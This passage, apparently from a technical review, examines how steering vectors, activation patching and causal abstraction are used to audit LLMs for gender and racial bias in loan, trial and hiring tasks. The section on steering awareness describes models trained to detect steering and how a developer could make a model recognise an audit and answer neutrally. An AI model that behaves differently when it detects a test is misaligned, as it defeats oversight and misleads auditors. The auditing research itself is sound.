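Cyberey and colleagues tested their explanation by adding first names, graded by how feminine they are, to the applications. Llama's scores differed by −4.26 points between the two extremes, about six times the effect of stating the gender. An ordinary change to the text can therefore produce a sizeable gap in the direction that steering indicated. For Fin-Llama3, the gap was −1.84, which again matches the direction found by steering but not by the explicit swap. This is the study's best evidence that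 the method detects something real. An auditor relying on the explicit swap would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how Fin-Llama3 treats applicants with feminine names.

The sizes of the effects agree less well. Llama's name gap of −4.26 covers the full distance from masculine to feminine, so it should be compared with −10.2, twice its steering slope of −5.11. The steering effect is then 2.4 times the name effect for Llama and 4 times for Fin-Llama3. The larger effect could be legitimate if an application can convey more about gender than a first name does, or the steering could be too strong. Names also carry information about age, class and ethnicity, so part of the −4.26 may have nothing to do with gender.

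The name test needs no access to the model's internals. An auditor who thought of graded names at the start would have found the gap without any steering, though there are endless cues an auditor could try. A large slope is a reason to keep looking after an explicit swap has shown no difference, but it doesn't indicate where to look. Cyberey and colleagues note that the method can't identify which phrases in an application affect the output.

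### Race in the trials

Steering had its largest effects in the trials, where the study has no equivalent of the graded names. The task builds on work by Hofmann and colleagues, who studied prejudice against speakers of African American Language, a dialect of English. Each prompt describes a hypothetical defendant, and the only evidence is something the defendant said. The basic black-box test compares sentences in that dialect with matching sentences in White Mainstream English. A second test states the defendant's race outright, as in "A black man" or "A white woman".

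The researchers also built two race vectors, one from dialect sentences and one from the texts people wrote in the voices of people of different races. Positive numbers below mean more convictions for Black defendants.

| Model | Dialect swap (points) | Stated race (points) | Slope, dialect vector | Slope, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
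| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | +2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

In every model, stating that the defendant was Black lowered the conviction rate, by 6 to 15 percentage points, while steering towards "Black" raised it. The effects measured by the two black-box tests also differ greatly in size, and for Saul they have opposite signs. Cyberey and colleagues treat this as evidence that black-box results depend too much on how the auditor writes the test.

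But both black-box results could be correct, because they measure responses to different things. A model might be lenient when a prompt mentions race, perhaps because its developer trained it to avoid looking racist, and still react differently to dialect. A court that typed "a black man" into one of these models would get the lower conviction rate regardless of the slope. The steering results don't agree in sign with the stated-race test for any of the models, and they agree with the dialect test only for Saul. For the other three, the study doesn't show that changing a real prompt would produce the bias that steering indicates.

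Cyberey and colleagues offer a partial explanation. When they extracted the race vectors, the models often assigned a dialect sentence to a different group from the one in the dataset. The vector is based on the model's classifications, so its positive end represents text that the model would classify as Black, which may not match how Black speakers talk. This is useful for studying the model's own associations, but it is a problem for an auditor who has to report how the system treats Black defendants.

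The agreement between the two vectors is stronger evidence. Both give the same sign for convictions in every model, and similar sizes in three of the four. For those three models, their cosine similarity is between 0.68 and 0.84, where 1 means identical directions and random directions in a space this large would score close to 0. However, both vectors come from a method that relies on how the same model classifies texts by group. If this classification mixes race with something else, such as poverty or informal speech, both vectors could contain the same mixture, so their agreement shows that the measurement is consistent but not that it measures race.

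For Saul, the results aren't even consistent, with one vector giving a slope of 19.66 and the other 4.62. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the slopes differ because the vectors come from different layers and have different scales. That may well be right, but it would mean that the study's most striking number depends heavily on the choice of vector. Even a slope of 4.62 would be a serious finding for a model trained on legal text, if it held up. The slopes for death sentences were smaller, at 3.81 and 1.58 for Saul and almost zero for Qwen.

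### Where steering found little

In admissions and the medical exam, most differences were below one percentage point with either method. Cyberey and colleagues say in the revised paper that they included these tasks to show that steering doesn't find bias everywhere. Llama's results support this, since its gender slope was −5.11 for loans but only −0.21 for admissions, so steering isn't simply disrupting the model's behavior. As with a gradient, though, a low slope can also mean that the model was already sure of its answer.

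The admissions results also suggest that steering can miss an effect. When the researchers stated applicants' gender and race as well as their names, Black applicants had higher acceptance rates than white ones, by 0.66 points in Llama, 1.98 in Ministral and 3.18 in Qwen. The two race vectors gave slopes of 0.88 and 0.14 for Qwen. Even doubled, these are well below 3.18, so an auditor who relied on steering alone would have underestimated how much Qwen responds to a stated race. For Ministral, the slopes were −1.31 and −1.05, the opposite direction from the effect of stating race. For Llama, they were small and had opposite signs, at −0.15 and +0.25.

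### Did the push change only gender?

Even where the results from steering and names agree, the vector might affect the score partly through another concept. Cyberey and colleagues checked this with first-order Sobol indices, which measure the share of the output's variance that each input explains by itself. They reasoned that if steering changed only gender, inputs such as credit history should matter as much as they did before steering.

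Without gender information, Llama's index was 0.33 for credit history and 0.28 for employment duration. Steering raised the first to 0.34 and either left the second at 0.28 or lowered it to 0.27, depending on the vector. Across all four models, steering changed none of the five largest indices by more than 0.01. Stating the gender changed them by up to 0.02, and adding names changed them by up to 0.07. Steering had a larger effect in admissions, where Ministral's index for grades fell from 0.63 to as low as 0.58. Stating gender and race raised that index to 0.69.

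These results show that steering hardly changes the relative importance of the listed inputs in the loan task, but not that it changes gender alone. Adding the same amount to every applicant's score leaves the variance, and therefore every index, unchanged. If the "male" end of the vector also carried a general impression of carelessness that raised everyone's risk by five points, the model would still pass the check. The researchers also averaged the indices over strengths from 0 to 1. This range covers only the female half, and averaging could hide changes that cancel out.

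Steering often changes more than its target. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five common steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both of which are in the 2026 audit. Some combinations of method, model and target behaviour caused severe entanglement, in which steering one behaviour also changed others. The study covered safety-related behaviours, so it doesn't show that the gender vector has such side effects, but it makes them a realistic concern.

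The study doesn't test the effect of pushing the activations equally far in directions unrelated to gender, such as random ones or a vector for the past tense, though this would require only running the same code with other vectors. Llama's loan-score slope of −5.11 would be striking if those pushes typically changed the score by 0.2 points per unit, but would mean little if they changed it by 4. The omission matters most for the trials, whose prompts contain almost no evidence about guilt, so a push in many directions might be enough to change the verdict.

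### Choosing a threshold

The last step of the audit compares the slope with ε, but Cyberey and colleagues never give ε a value. They describe Llama's slope of 3.21 for convictions as "little sensitivity" to race, but call its slope of −5.11 for loans a substantial bias that the explicit swap missed. The threshold for the slope's size is presumably between 3.21 and 5.11, though the two decisions might need different thresholds.

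With the threshold ε at 3 points per unit, Llama fails the loan audit, and Ministral and Qwen pass. Fin-Llama3 fails with the first vector (3.66) and passes with the second (2.15). With ε at 1, Ministral also fails with the first vector (2.36) and passes with the second (0.93). For convictions, whether Saul passes depends on the vector at any threshold between 4.62 and 19.66. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average slope, as they can in a group difference.

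An auditor could derive ε from a legal or ethical tolerance. If the bank may rate men and women at most 2 points apart, ε should be 1 point per unit, because λ spans two units from the male end to the female end. That conversion makes sense only if those ends match the differences between real applications, so the auditor would first have to set k from the applications. The auditor could instead set ε just above the slopes that irrelevant directions produce. This tests whether gender has a larger effect than irrelevant directions do, but not whether the effect is large enough to matter.

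Whichever basis the auditor uses, they should choose ε, the vector and the layer before seeing the results. Otherwise, a bank whose model fails with one vector could report only the result from the other.

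## When does an audit show what really causes a model's output?

A claim about why a model gave an output is causally faithful if the factor it names causes that output under the conditions the claim covers. For example, "Gender affects the risk score" could be true of applications that include a first name and false of those that don't. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and let the measure depend on the explanation's purpose, since an explanation may have to be exact for some inputs and only roughly right for others.

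Reports of internal tests often move between four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | In the loan audit | Least evidence that supports it | Can a black-box test show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The activations contain the applicant's gender | A probe predicts gender on new applications, and does better than one trained on random labels | Only indirectly: if swapping the gender changes the score, the information must be in there somewhere |
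| Changing it can change the output | A push along the gender direction moves the score | The push moves the score more than random pushes of the same length | Not for a particular direction |
| It does change the output on ordinary inputs | Otherwise identical men and women get different scores | Matched pairs of realistic applications, or activations exchanged between them | Yes, for the cues the auditor varies |
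| It does so by the stated route | The difference passes through this direction at this layer | Exchanging or removing only this direction creates or closes the gap, and control directions don't | No |

Each claim implies the ones above it, but evidence for a claim doesn't establish the ones below it. For example, in the earlier toy model, a strong enough push changed the score even though ordinary men and women got equal scores.

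The bank's invariance requirement concerns ordinary applications, so a matched-pair test can show a violation without internal evidence. Internal evidence is more useful when the matched pairs show no difference but the auditor can't try every cue, or when the bank needs to locate a fault to repair it.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

The theory of causal abstraction sets the strictest formal standard for a claim about the route. The auditor writes the explanation as a small causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. For the bank, the variables might be credit quality, gender and a score that depends on both. The auditor then matches each variable to part of the language model's activations, such as one direction at one layer.

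Interchange interventions test whether the small model matches the language model. The auditor runs the model on one input, the base, but replaces some of its activations with those from another input, the source. Activation patching is an example. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, the small model is an abstraction of the language model if every interchange in the small model produces the same output as the matching interchange in the language model.

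Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is "True" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Suppose the base is triangle–triangle and triangle–square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "False". The source begins with square–triangle, which doesn't match. If we replace the base's result for its first pair with the source's, neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes "True". A network that follows this algorithm must also switch to "True" when we copy the activations that are supposed to hold the first result from the source run into the base run.

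Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchanges on which the network and the algorithm agree. This tiny task has only 81 possible inputs, but they make 6,561 combinations of a base and a source, or more than half a million if the two intermediate results come from different sources. A language model has far more possible inputs, so an audit can test only a sample of the interchanges.

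The bank's model would have to pass two kinds of interchange test. Moving the gender value from a woman's application into a man's should change his score by the amount the rule predicts. If the value is instead moved between two women with different jobs, neither score should change. An auditor could easily forget this second test, but it would reveal whether the "gender" direction also encodes occupation.

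Researchers working on large networks aim for an approximate match, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). A high score also means little if the auditor can match variables to activations however they like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. The standard therefore depends on an assumption about how models store information, usually that they store each concept along a straight direction.

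Black-box tests fit into the same framework because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, any input–output behaviour is a causal model with two variables. A matched-pair test can fully support a claim about the input and the output, but it doesn't test anything between them.

### Checks for an internal test

Few audits will run a full causal abstraction analysis. The checks below are cheaper, and each catches a particular error.

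| Check | What the loan auditor does | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Removal as well as addition | Removes the gender direction from both versions of a matched pair and sees whether the gap closes | Confusing a route the model could use with one it does use |
| Random and unrelated vectors of equal length | Repeats the audit with random directions and with, say, a past-tense vector | Mistaking a general disturbance for an effect of gender |
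| Values within the natural range | Compares the pushed activations with those of real applications | Reporting an effect that no application could produce |
| Unchanged behaviour on other matters | Asks the pushed model for the applicant's job or the size of the loan | Using a vector that changes more than gender |
| Graded response to dose | Tries many strengths in both directions | Mistaking a breakdown at extreme strengths for sensitivity |
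| Replication with a vector from other data | Extracts a new vector from different texts | Measuring a quirk of the first set of texts |
| A prediction confirmed on real inputs | Predicts what an edit to the text will do, then makes the edit | Reporting an effect that exists only under steering |

An auditor can best show that an effect matters outside the laboratory by confirming a prediction on real inputs, and the prediction can be numerical. Suppose steering lowers the score by 5 points per unit of λ, and changing the first name from masculine to feminine moves the activations of real applications by 0.6 units along the gender direction. The name change should then lower the score by about 3 points. If it does, the direction probably carries the effect of the name. If the score falls by only 0.2 points, steering may exaggerate the direction's effect in ordinary use, or another route may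 cancel the effect. If it falls by 8 points, most of the effect must come through another route.

In the same example, if the direction accounts for 3 points of the 8-point gap, removing it from both versions should leave a gap of about 5 points.

An audit can pass one check and still have errors that the other checks would catch. For example, the two race vectors in the 2026 steering audit mostly agreed, but that audit had no random-vector check.

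### When a model repairs itself

Removing a concept from a model may not show whether the model needs it, because models can compensate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on this self-repair in large language models. When researchers disabled one component, later components that were normally inactive performed its function. The output then changes less than it should, so the disabled component looks unimportant.

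So if the gap in the loan audit remains after the direction is removed, the direction may never have caused it, or later layers may have reconstructed the applicant's gender from other information in the activations. Removing the direction at every later layer too makes this reconstruction less likely, but increases the risk of damaging something else.

Self-repair, in which other components compensate for what was removed, mainly undermines negative results. It can't explain a result where removing the gender direction closes the gap and removing random directions doesn't. A matched-pair test avoids the problem because the auditor doesn't disable anything.

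### The "interpretability illusion"

Makelov and colleagues' main finding, which is more troubling for intervention methods, is that copying part of an activation can make a model behave just as an explanation predicts, even though the model doesn't normally work that way.

Their simplest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which always equals x. The first value has no influence on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could influence the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. If we run the network on x = 1 but replace the component along the diagonal between the first two values with the one from x = 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The diagonal therefore appears to carry x, although in every normal run the signal travels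 through the third value.

They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small on the recipient-naming task described earlier. They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction until copying along it produces the desired output. Copying along the trained direction in one feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but copying that layer's entire activation strengthened the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the next set of weights maps to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

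Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the same removal test to the small network's third hidden value, which both sides agree carries x. The value lost 80% of its effect, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because copying along the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often perform the same function together, so one that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. If better examples were found, Wu and colleagues would treat them as interesting evidence of "latent causal structure".

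The choice of word matters less to an auditor than the claim being made. A dormant route is evidence of what the model could do, not of how it treats ordinary applicants. Wu and colleagues seem right that the removal test is a poor way to tell a dormant route from one in use. Comparing the direction with the layer's whole activation is a better way.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns that comparison into a general check. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. Trained directions often have a larger effect, even though they are only part of the activation. On one published benchmark, the typical score for distributed alignment search was two to three times the score for copying the whole activation.

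For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, and the score rises by 1 for each unit of either. If swapping the applicant's gender changes the activation by (1, 0), copying the whole change raises the score by 1. Copying only the part of the change along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves the activation by about (0.854, 0.354) and raises the score by about 1.21. The extra 0.21 comes from the second number, which the gender swap doesn't change. Training that rewards a larger effect will find such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of copying everything, most of the excess disappeared.

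They recommend also measuring the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place, and reporting the trained direction's effect as a multiple of it. They advise against treating a trained direction's effect as stronger evidence because it exceeds that of the whole activation. If copying the whole activation has no effect, moving the answer with one direction doesn't show that the network uses that place. In one sentence they tested, a trained direction moved the answer by 49% of the effect of switching the whole input, while copying the whole activation at the same place moved it by at most about 4%.

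The comparison measures the size of an effect and can't show that a direction represents the right concept. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in GPT-2's running total and, after checking it, judged it faithful. Its effect was 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for copying the whole running total, so a direction can have a larger effect than the full copy and still be broadly right.

If two applications have the same number of tokens in the same positions, copying every token's activation at one layer from one run to the other reproduces the input swap exactly. The matched-pair difference is therefore the most useful reference value for the effect of steering from the male end to the female end, and an auditor who has run matched pairs already has it. If steering moves the score by 10 points and the swap moves it by 1, that swap didn't produce the other 9, and the auditor has to find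 a real cue that does.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested interchanges, so their figures don't apply to steering, where the auditor chooses how far to move the activations. Their theory does favour the kind of vector used in the 2026 audit, a direction computed from average differences and not trained for effect. Such a direction should show no excess when copied between inputs, at least if the inputs differ along a single line and the effects are small.

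### Activations that no input produces

Dormant routes are one case of a wider problem, which is that interventions can push a model's activations outside their natural range. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common techniques, including patching with a mean-difference vector, and found that all three did this.

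This can happen even if every number in the activation looks ordinary. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Checking only how far a push goes along the gender direction would miss this, because the distance may be normal for women in general but impossible for an applicant with this particular history.

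Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which a mean-difference vector can produce the expected output through a unit that natural inputs never activate. The network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and the unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) from a four-number activation. The mean A activation minus the mean B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to the B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's value from zero to 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network now outputs "A", but only because of this unit. For the other B input in the example, the same vector works through a unit that natural A inputs do activate, so one vector can give misleading results for some applicants and sound results for others.

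In an extended version of the network, the same push produced a third class, C, in some contexts. An auditor who steers with only one version of the bank's instructions could miss this kind of dependence on context.

Pushing an activation outside its natural range is sometimes harmless. If the unusual part lies in directions that later layers ignore, it can't affect the output. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made, and an extreme push can still show that a causal route exists.

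Interventions can keep activations close to their normal range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a check of this on Google's Gemma 3. After steering, patching and adding noise, activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths stayed within about 10% of the original lengths. The interventions moved activations about as far at a neighbouring token but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence there, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain the results.

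The similarity figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Natural activations at the same position were nearly parallel, with cosines mostly between 0.997 and 1, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusual. When activations share such a large component, a push can also be extreme along the one direction that matters while barely changing the overall cosine. The comparison with a neighbouring token is better evidence.

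Steering a model strongly enough degrades its output. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the summaries written by 13 models of up to 70 billion weights. A strength of 1 meant adding the full average difference between two sets of contrasting texts. Quality fell substantially at strengths above 2, though the main experiments tested nothing between 2 and 5, so the decline could begin anywhere in that range. For toxicity, it began above 1. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as good news in a summary steered towards positive sentiment, and then repeated words associated with it. Output from larger models degraded less.

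Pushing too hard can also make the model break down in the loan audit, though the threshold of 2 doesn't apply there because that audit measures strength on a different scale. The loan score depends only on the words "Good" and "Bad", so it wouldn't show the breakdown. The auditor should report the combined probability of the two labels at every strength, and have the pushed model write a few sentences about the applicant. If the model invents a missed payment, the change in the score doesn't reflect gender alone.

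Dose curves help identify these cases. In the summaries, sentiment rose steadily with intervention strength. In one safety-trained model, toxicity stayed near zero until a strength of about 2, then appeared as the text degraded. Braun and colleagues attribute this to activations leaving their usual distribution. A flat stretch followed by a jump is a warning sign but not proof, since a probability near 0 or 1 also responds slowly at first. Plotting the gap between the two logits avoids this problem.

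Steering can have side effects before the text breaks down. Steering for toxicity also made the summaries more negative, though steering for sentiment did not change toxicity. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that steering for one behaviour also changed how often attacks got past a model's safety training. An auditor who checks only the target concept would miss these effects.

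### Concepts that don't follow a straight line

The straight-line assumption behind steering vectors doesn't always hold. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B as it answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They found that its activations for the seven possible answers formed a loop. Activations for ages and letters lay along open curves.

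They then moved activations from one answer to another in 50 steps. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they followed a straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint an unrelated word sometimes became more likely than any day.

This matters for a loan audit because age is a variable in the German credit data and a protected characteristic in many places. The midpoint of a straight line between the activations for a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old may not resemble the activations for any 45-year-old. The model's behavior at that point would then be weak evidence of how it treats middle-aged applicants, and a single slope across the whole line would have no clear meaning. The auditor could instead follow the curve, or exchange activations only between real applicants of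 different ages.

The objection is weaker for an audit that compares men with women, because both ends of the line can be averages of real activations. It still applies to values in between and to applicants who fit neither group. Wurgaft and colleagues also studied arithmetic in which the age was the answer, and a model may represent an applicant's age differently when it judges credit.

### Whether a steering vector is unique

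An auditor who reports "the gender direction" implies that there is only one. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the output can't identify it. For small pushes, the change in the logits is approximately αJv, where α is the strength, v the vector and J the matrix of gradients from activation to logits. If some direction v₀ has no effect on the logits, then Jv₀ = 0 and

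J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

The vectors v and v + v₀ therefore steer the model identically. If J maps at least one nonzero vector to zero, infinitely many vectors steer the model the same way v does.

Their experiments support a weaker conclusion than their proof does. They steered two models for five traits, such as politeness, and added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector. The added vectors made little difference to the scores that classifiers gave the text for each trait. But when the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved the logits 54% to 105% as much as steering did, so the model's output had clearly changed in ways the classifiers didn't measure.

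In another test, two sentiment vectors for Llama pointed in substantially opposed directions (cosine −0.54) but produced similar sentiment scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as a striking case of equivalence. It could equally mean that neither vector had much effect on sentiment at the strength tested.

The size of those logit changes is a good reason to use control vectors, because a push of equal length in an irrelevant direction can disturb the output about as much as the concept vector does. Random directions may be too easy a comparison, and vectors for unrelated concepts are a harder test. In Llama, Venkatesh and Kurapath found that activations from 200 prompts varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. That number would probably grow with more varied prompts, but most random directions would still point mainly where activations hardly vary.

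With a fixed push, the uniqueness problem doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to know how the output responds, because any of the equivalent vectors will do. The 2026 audit sets the length of its push from the positions of sample texts along the vector, so the choice of vector affects the result. Suppose we mix the gender direction equally with a direction along which the texts don't vary and which the output ignores. The texts then spread 1.41 times less widely along the mixed vector, which shortens the push by the same factor. Only 1/1.41 of the shortened push goes in the gender direction, so the slope is halved even though the model hasn't changed.

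The extraction method narrows the choice of vector because it uses the activations of gendered texts as well as the model's output. Extracting vectors from other data and testing predictions about real edits narrow it further. An auditor can then defend the claim that a vector extracted this way predicted the effect of particular edits, but not the claim that it is the model's only representation of gender.

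### Models that can tell they are being steered

Steering tests usually assume that the model can't detect the intervention. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) showed that training can make that assumption false. They fine-tuned seven open models to report whether someone had added a concept vector to their activations and to name the concept. The best of them, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training, named the right concept in 71.2% of cases, and raised no false alarms. Before the training, the seven models detected between 0% and about 8% of vectors.

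In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was close to zero at strengths below 1 and exceeded 90% by a strength of 2. The model also detected about 90% of vectors computed from average differences or similar methods, but almost none from methods whose vectors pointed in other directions. The 2026 audit computes its vectors from weighted averages, so a model trained in this way would probably detect them if they were applied strongly enough.

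Detecting the steering didn't help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because the originals more often produced garbled text under strong steering.

So the result gives little reason to distrust a steering audit of an ordinary model today, but it does show that a developer could train a model to recognise the test. To cheat, the developer would also have to train the model to answer neutrally whenever it detected steering, which the study didn't attempt. Auditors can make this harder by using vectors from several extraction methods, keeping the steering weak, and swapping activations between real applications. They should also confirm that the weights they test are the ones the bank uses. Black-box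 auditors face a similar problem, since models already recognise a plain name swap as a fairness test without special training.

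## Can a model that treats groups equally still be biased inside?

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a mortgage study from May 2026, Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann report that a model passed their matched-pair tests, but steering it along a race direction still changed its decisions. The two Bank of England researchers, who wrote in a personal capacity, conclude that testing outputs isn't enough to show that a model is safe to use. Their steering results only weakly support that conclusion, but other studies give better reasons to worry.

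### Equal approvals, different activations

Each application listed a name, credit score, income, loan amount, county and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The two applications in each of 1,500 pairs differed only in the name, which came from lists of 15 Black-associated and 15 White-associated names. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 48 layers, could answer only "A" for approve or "B" for deny.

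The model approved 27.27% of applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decision differed in 22 pairs, favouring the White-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10, a split that could easily occur by chance (p = 0.83). These counts give a 95% interval for the gap of roughly −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points, so any racial gap is very small for applications like these.

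Tripathy and Buckmann then subtracted the average last-token activation for White-associated names from the average for Black-associated names at each layer. The length of this difference vector rose from near zero to about 1,200 in the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. They think the model amplifies information about race, learns not to use it, and suppresses it in the last layer as a fail-safe.

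The raw lengths are a poor guide because the activations grow too. The difference was about 1% of the size of an activation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew roughly in proportion to the activations. The final drop may just be a rescaling, because Gemma brings each activation to a standard size before converting it into logits, and the software library used in the study normally stores the last activation after that step. The cosine similarity between the activations of paired applications also fell slightly there, whereas it should have risen if the model had removed information about race.

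### Turning approvals into denials

For the steering test, Tripathy and Buckmann took 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applications with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. They multiplied the difference vector by a strength between 5 and 40 and added it to the activations at one layer at a time. When they pushed the 32 approved applications with White-associated names towards "Black" at layers 18 to 24, almost all became denials at strength 40. Few decisions reversed when they pushed denied applications with White-associated names towards "Black", or applications with Black-associated names towards "White".

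They see this as a hidden bias that works in only one direction, but most of the asymmetry is unsurprising. If moving towards "Black" lowers the chance of approval, it won't turn denials into approvals, and moving towards "White" won't turn approvals into denials. The only surprise is that moving towards "White" rarely turned denials into approvals for applicants with Black-associated names.

Even that may have an ordinary explanation. The model denied nearly three quarters of applications, including many with very low credit scores. Suppose "approve" leads by 2 logits for one applicant and trails by 6 for another. A 3-logit shift can reverse the first decision but not the second, even though it changes the gap equally for both. Comparing changes in the gap instead of counting reversals would avoid this problem.

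The results also varied between models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B treated the two groups of names equally too, but steering was most effective on applications with Black-associated names, and in later layers. Steering Meta's Llama-3.1-8B produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where steering had an effect, "A" and "B" together received less than half of the probability, so the model no longer gave a usable answer. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the model is too small. The steering may instead have been too strong, since Llama-3.1-8B gave usable results in the steering audit of January 2026, which based its steering strengths on a range measured on the model.

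Sparse autoencoders found no race features in Gemma at any of four layers. The model may represent race across many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it. The difference vector might also reflect many small differences between two lists of names, of which race is only one.

In further tests, an automated search found instructions that made Gemma approve fewer applicants with Black-associated names. Retraining a tiny fraction of its weights also produced a racial gap.

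### How large were the pushes?

A strength of 1 adds the average difference between the two groups, which is roughly what changing the name does at that layer. The study used strengths from 5 to 40, and the strongest was about 40% of the size of a typical activation. The matched pairs showed that changing the name itself has almost no effect on decisions. In the earlier toy model, only an unnaturally large value of gender affected the score. The reversals similarly show that very large changes can alter the model's decisions, but they don't show how it treats ordinary applicants.

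The model may give equal approvals because the difference between the names is small, without later layers suppressing it. Suppose a push of strength 40 is just enough to overturn an approval that leads by 4 logits. If the effect is proportional and changing the name amounts to a push of strength 1, the change shifts the decision by 0.1 logits and would alter only decisions that were within 0.1 logits of a tie.

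Pushing approved applications the same distance in the opposite direction had little effect, so a general breakdown is unlikely to explain Gemma's reversals. But most vectors that affect the logit gap will lower it in one direction and raise it in the other. The comparison therefore shows that the direction matters, but it doesn't show that the direction represents race.

Tripathy and Buckmann ran two other tests intended to show that the vector carries meaningful information about race. In the first, they took difference vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed every approval at a strength of only 10, which they take as evidence that the late-layer difference is more than noise. However, they did not rescale the vectors to the same length, and the difference only begins to grow around layer 24. If layer 24's own vector had a length of 100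 and layer 46's had a length of 1,200, adding the later vector at strength 10 would make as large a change as adding the earlier one at strength 120.

The second test was a placebo, in which both names in a pair came from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were much less effective at reversing approvals, but they were also much shorter, and the study reports no test with vectors of equal length. The design may partly explain why they were shorter. If both names are drawn at random from the same list, their differences tend to cancel when averaged over many pairs, regardless of how the model treats race. A stricter placebo would compare two fixed lists of White-associated names, such as older and younger ones, and lengthen that vector to match the race vector.

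The vector may still have something to do with race despite these problems. It came from a contrast between racially associated names, and Gemma presumably represents those associations. But the size of the push could explain much of both results. Repeating the tests with vectors of equal length would check this and take little compute.

### Realistic prompts can reveal a gap

Changing the prompt gives better evidence that equal outcomes can be fragile. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models more than 100 real résumés for IT jobs and varied the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. When the prompts were otherwise bare, the four open models had average racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points.

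The researchers then added the name of a real employer, Meta, along with job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gemma-3-12B, the main model in the mortgage study, now recommended interviews for Black candidates 7 to 13 points more often than for White candidates with the same résumés. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had average gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning before the answer reduced the gaps, but they returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the strongest candidates. Whenever a clear bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates, even after the researchers deleted the diversity-related language from Meta's description.

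To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations. They found race and gender directions from average differences between groups on a separate set of synthetic decision scenarios. Then, at every layer and token, they moved each activation along both directions to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If White candidates averaged 6 along the race direction and Black candidates averaged 2, every activation would end up at 4 along that direction. The calculation is the same as steering to the neutral point in the January 2026 audit, with the midpoint as neutral.

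The table shows Gemma-3-12B's gaps in interview rates, in percentage points. Positive numbers favour Black or female candidates.

| Instruction in the prompt | Race, before | Race, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of the law | 12.6 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Strong warning against any discrimination | 9.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
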